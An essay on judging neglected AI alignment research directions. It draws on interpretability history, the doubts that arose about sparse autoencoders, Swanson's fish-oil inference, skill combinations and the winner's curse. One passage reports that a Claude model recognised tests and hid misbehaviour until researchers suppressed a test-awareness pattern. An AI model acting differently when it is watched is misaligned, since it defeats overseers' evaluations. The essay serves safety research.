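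The researchers had expected a mess, but they could understand many of the neurons and connections. Some neurons seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, its response gradually faded while the response of a neuron tuned to the next angle grew. The weights showed that simpler detectors in an earlier layer excited the neuron when short pieces of the curve were in the right places, and inhibited it when the pieces faced the wrong way. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because a mistaken one would probably have failed the test.

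Many researchers doubted that neurons people could interpret were typical. Some argued that networks mainly respond to texture and small local patterns, or that these neurons mattered less than the rest. Others suggested that researchers had misread the neurons they claimed to understand.

Olah and colleagues also reported a serious problem. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 possible connections to untangle. In one case, a neuron detected only cars, but the next layer spread this information across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. This was an early example of superposition, which sparse autoencoders later tried to undo. The researchers described the evidence that different networks learn the same features as only anecdotal.

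### Why so few others had looked

A few months earlier, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had summarised Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), warning that the summary was his own interpretation. By his account, Olah expected plenty of easy discoveries in interpretability, but thought that academics had little reason to look for them. Machine learning researchers got jobs and promotions by publishing conference papers, usually ones that set a new record on a benchmark, and explaining an existing network didn't do that. Olah had founded a journal, *Distill*, partly so that people could get academic credit for this kind of work.

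Olah depended less on that system than most people did. He had no undergraduate degree, and in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* he recalls that the adults in his life came to accept his unusual plans after somebody gave him $100,000 to work on things.

The absence of other researchers was therefore fairly weak evidence against the direction, and strong private evidence could easily outweigh it.

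The hand-built detectors were good evidence that people can understand parts of a vision network, but weaker evidence for a far more ambitious claim. Hubinger reports that Olah believed people could, with enough effort, turn a whole network into code they could understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Few people in AI safety shared this belief. Curve detectors were some evidence for it, but you would also expect to find them if only the simplest parts of a network were understandable. If they gave a likelihood ratio of 20 for the modest claim, they might give a ratio of only two for the ambitious one.

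### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

The area grew quickly once researchers turned to language models, and two groups published similar results with sparse autoencoders in 2023. *Zoom In* had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had more than twenty, from AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations.

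By then some of the field's leading researchers were losing confidence in its most popular tool. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of a nine-billion-parameter language model, then tested them on new kinds of request, including some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier that used a few interpretable features to do better on these requests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

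The opposite happened. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, was almost perfect even on the new requests. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the researchers notice flaws in their data, such as a difference in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

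A 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well and still miss most of what produced it. Real networks may differ from the artificial data, but nobody knows their true features, so researchers can't run the same check on them.

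In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team's paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers should test their understanding on practical tasks and try simple methods first. One of its examples concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's usual tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, uses the same example to argue for the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He had once hoped for full reverse-engineering himself, but by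 July 2025 he was telling the interviewer Rob Wiblin that it would still help to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, alongside other safety methods.

The early group was right that much of what happens inside a network is understandable, and researchers now rely on this to investigate real models. The ambitious claim looks weaker than it did in 2023, though the DeepMind team doesn't rule it out. Starting this work in 2018 was a good decision whether or not the claim holds, because finding out took only a few people's time. It is harder to defend how much of the field later worked on one method before anyone had properly compared it with simple alternatives.

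The DeepMind team now recommends giving open-ended exploration a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and dropping a project that can't then pass an objective test. A commenter objected that researchers can seldom say in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. The team concedes that its approach may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about the extent. The policy might not have stopped Olah, though, because a successful prediction about a model counts as an objective test, and the hand-built curve detectors would have qualified.

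### Fish oil and cold fingers

Private information can come from public sources. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, used only published work to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such links, describes Swanson's reasoning. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Articles on diet reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson examined 34 articles from the first group and 25 from the second. Neither group cited the other, and the people who knew one half of the argument never read the other half.

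In 1989, Swanson could point to a controlled trial at Albany Medical College whose researchers thought fish oil might help patients tolerate cold. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules, and that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson used the same approach to link magnesium with migraine, among other things.

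The story makes the method look easier than it was. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's in the medical literature by the number of connections, and fish oil came 1,025th. Swanson hadn't searched that way, so this doesn't count against him, but it shows how many indirect links there are. Noticing one isn't much evidence in itself. Swanson also had a specific mechanism and a specific reason why specialists had missed it.

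### Rare combinations of skills

Wentworth (2019), in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*, gives a general explanation for gaps of this kind. Becoming the best in the world at one skill is very hard, but becoming so good at two that nobody is better at both is much easier. His example is macroeconomic modelling and proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Someone good at both may be the best-qualified person for any problem that needs both, even if thousands of people are better at each.

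There are too many combinations of specialties for people to exhaust. With 100 specialties, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. (Wentworth gives 10,000 and a million, which count the same combination more than once.) But most combinations are probably useless. As Wentworth points out, few problems need both table tennis and sprinting. Your mix of skills also has to differ enough from other people's, because if theirs is almost the same, very few problems will suit you better than them.

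Screwtape, in *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* (2024), draws the gloomier conclusion that whole areas stay empty because nobody has the right combination of ordinary skills. Screwtape imagines that everyone has 100 points to divide among their abilities, so excelling at one leaves little for the rest, but admits that this is wrong because some people are better at many things. People with different skills can also work together, although they may struggle to understand each other.

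Very few people may have been able to judge an alignment direction that nobody has worked on. Suppose the direction requires two skills, each held independently by one alignment researcher in 20. Only one in 400 would have both. That is about two people if there are about 750 full-time technical safety researchers, as the earlier estimate suggested for late 2026.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory came to alignment through people with an unusual combination of skills. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed it over many years, using algebraic geometry, to explain how certain statistical models learn. Standard theory assumes that different settings of a model's parameters produce different predictions, so its results don't apply to neural networks, where many settings produce the same predictions.

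Watanabe's central formula measures how badly a region of possible settings accounts for the data, allowing for how precisely its parameters have to be set. For *n* training examples this is roughly

nL + λ ln n

where *L* is the average loss at the best setting in the region. The learning coefficient, λ, is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model, but can be much smaller in a neural network. For example, suppose a model predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x*, when *y* actually has nothing to do with *x*. The prediction is perfect whenever either *a* or *b* is zero, whatever the other one is. The standard theory would give a λ of 1 for two parameters, but the true value is ½, as if there were only one.

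The formula implies that a model may change abruptly as it learns. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. The first region has the lower total up to about 14,000 examples, then the second does. Some alignment researchers hope to use such changes to detect when a network acquires a new ability or goal. The main theoretical doubt is that Watanabe's results describe idealised Bayesian learning, and developers train real networks differently.

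Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who already worked in algebraic geometry, was one of the people who brought singular learning theory to alignment. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023, now works on it. Few alignment researchers could have assessed the theory earlier without spending months on the mathematics, so their absence was weak evidence about its quality. Knowing the mathematics mainly makes it easier to find out whether the theory helps with alignment, and isn't evidence that it will. Google DeepMind would welcome a method based on the theory, however complex, if it verifiably worked on an important task, the same standard it applies to sparse autoencoders.

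### The winner's curse

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions. When several companies bid for the right to drill an oil field, the one with the highest estimate of how much oil is there usually wins and tends to overpay. Private evidence can similarly lead people to overestimate the payoff of the research direction they choose.

Suppose that ten people separately test a direction that is in fact worthless, and each has a 10% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them is misled is

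1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The other nine or so researchers lose interest and say nothing. The one with the false positive obtained her result honestly and may never learn that anyone else tried.

Now suppose a good direction would give a positive result 60% of the time. If she is the only person who has run the test, her result is six times as likely if the direction is good, which raises the probability that it is good from 10% to 40%. If nine others also ran the test and got no positive results, the probability is below 0.1%. An outsider who hears only that at least one of the ten got a positive result should raise the probability from 10% to about 15%, because at least one positive result would occur almost every time with a good direction and 65% of the time with a bad one.

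Repeating the test on fresh data helps a great deal. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false positives in a row is only 1%, and the chance that any of ten people gets two is just under 10%. Repeating it doesn't help if the test itself is misleading. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues kept finding uses for sparse autoencoders that looked promising, but the advantages disappeared when they tried hard to find a good simple method to compare with. They recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked". Their resulting paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), reports that simple methods could do similarly well even at spotting flaws in data, where sparse autoencoders had looked useful.

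### Telling evidence from enthusiasm

Private information and enthusiasm can feel the same to the person who has them. These questions help to separate them.

- What exactly have you seen that the people who passed had not? "A hand-built copy behaves like the original" is an answer. "It seems really promising" isn't.
- Why didn't they have it? Swanson could say that the people who knew about fish oil did not read about Raynaud's. If you can't think of a reason, they may well have had it.
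- How often would you have got the same result if the direction were bad?
- Does it support the whole direction, or only the first step?
- Have you compared your method with the simplest alternative, and tried as hard to make the alternative work?
- What happens when you show the evidence to someone who passed? They may change their mind, or they may tell you about the month they spent on it in 2022.
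- What would make you stop, and when will you check? Google DeepMind advises researchers to set the date in advance, discuss the results with someone outside the project, and extend the deadline at most once.

### Better placed without knowing better

You can also have good reason to enter a neglected direction without believing that anyone has misjudged it. You may have a comparative advantage in it, meaning you are better suited to it, relative to your other options, than other researchers are. Suppose an experienced alignment researcher and a former neuroscientist are choosing between a popular direction and a neglected one. The invented figures below show how much each could expect to achieve in a year, after allowing for the chance of failure.

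| | Popular direction | Neglected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 10 | 6 |
| Former neuroscientist | 1 | 3 |

The experienced researcher is better at both directions. But if she works on the popular direction and the neuroscientist on the neglected one, they achieve 13 between them, compared with 7 if they swap. They can agree about every number in the table, including the chance that the neglected direction will fail, and still choose differently, because the experienced researcher has something better to do than work on the neglected direction and the neuroscientist doesn't.

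According to Hubinger, Olah made much the same pitch to neuroscientists and systems biologists. They already knew how to study circuits in living things, and he thought experiments on artificial networks would be much easier for them to run and would yield plenty of new, publishable results. The DeepMind team used comparative advantage to justify leaving complete reverse-engineering, because it decided that its skill at working with models' internals would be more useful on practical safety problems.

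An advantage over other people doesn't make the direction better. Suppose the neuroscientist's expected achievement of 3 assumes a 7.6% chance that the neglected direction is good, and she then learns that ten people, not one, have independently examined it and decided against it. The chance falls to 0.5% and her expected achievement to about 0.2. She would still give up less than the experienced researcher by working on it, but she would now do better by joining the popular direction, where she can expect to achieve 1.
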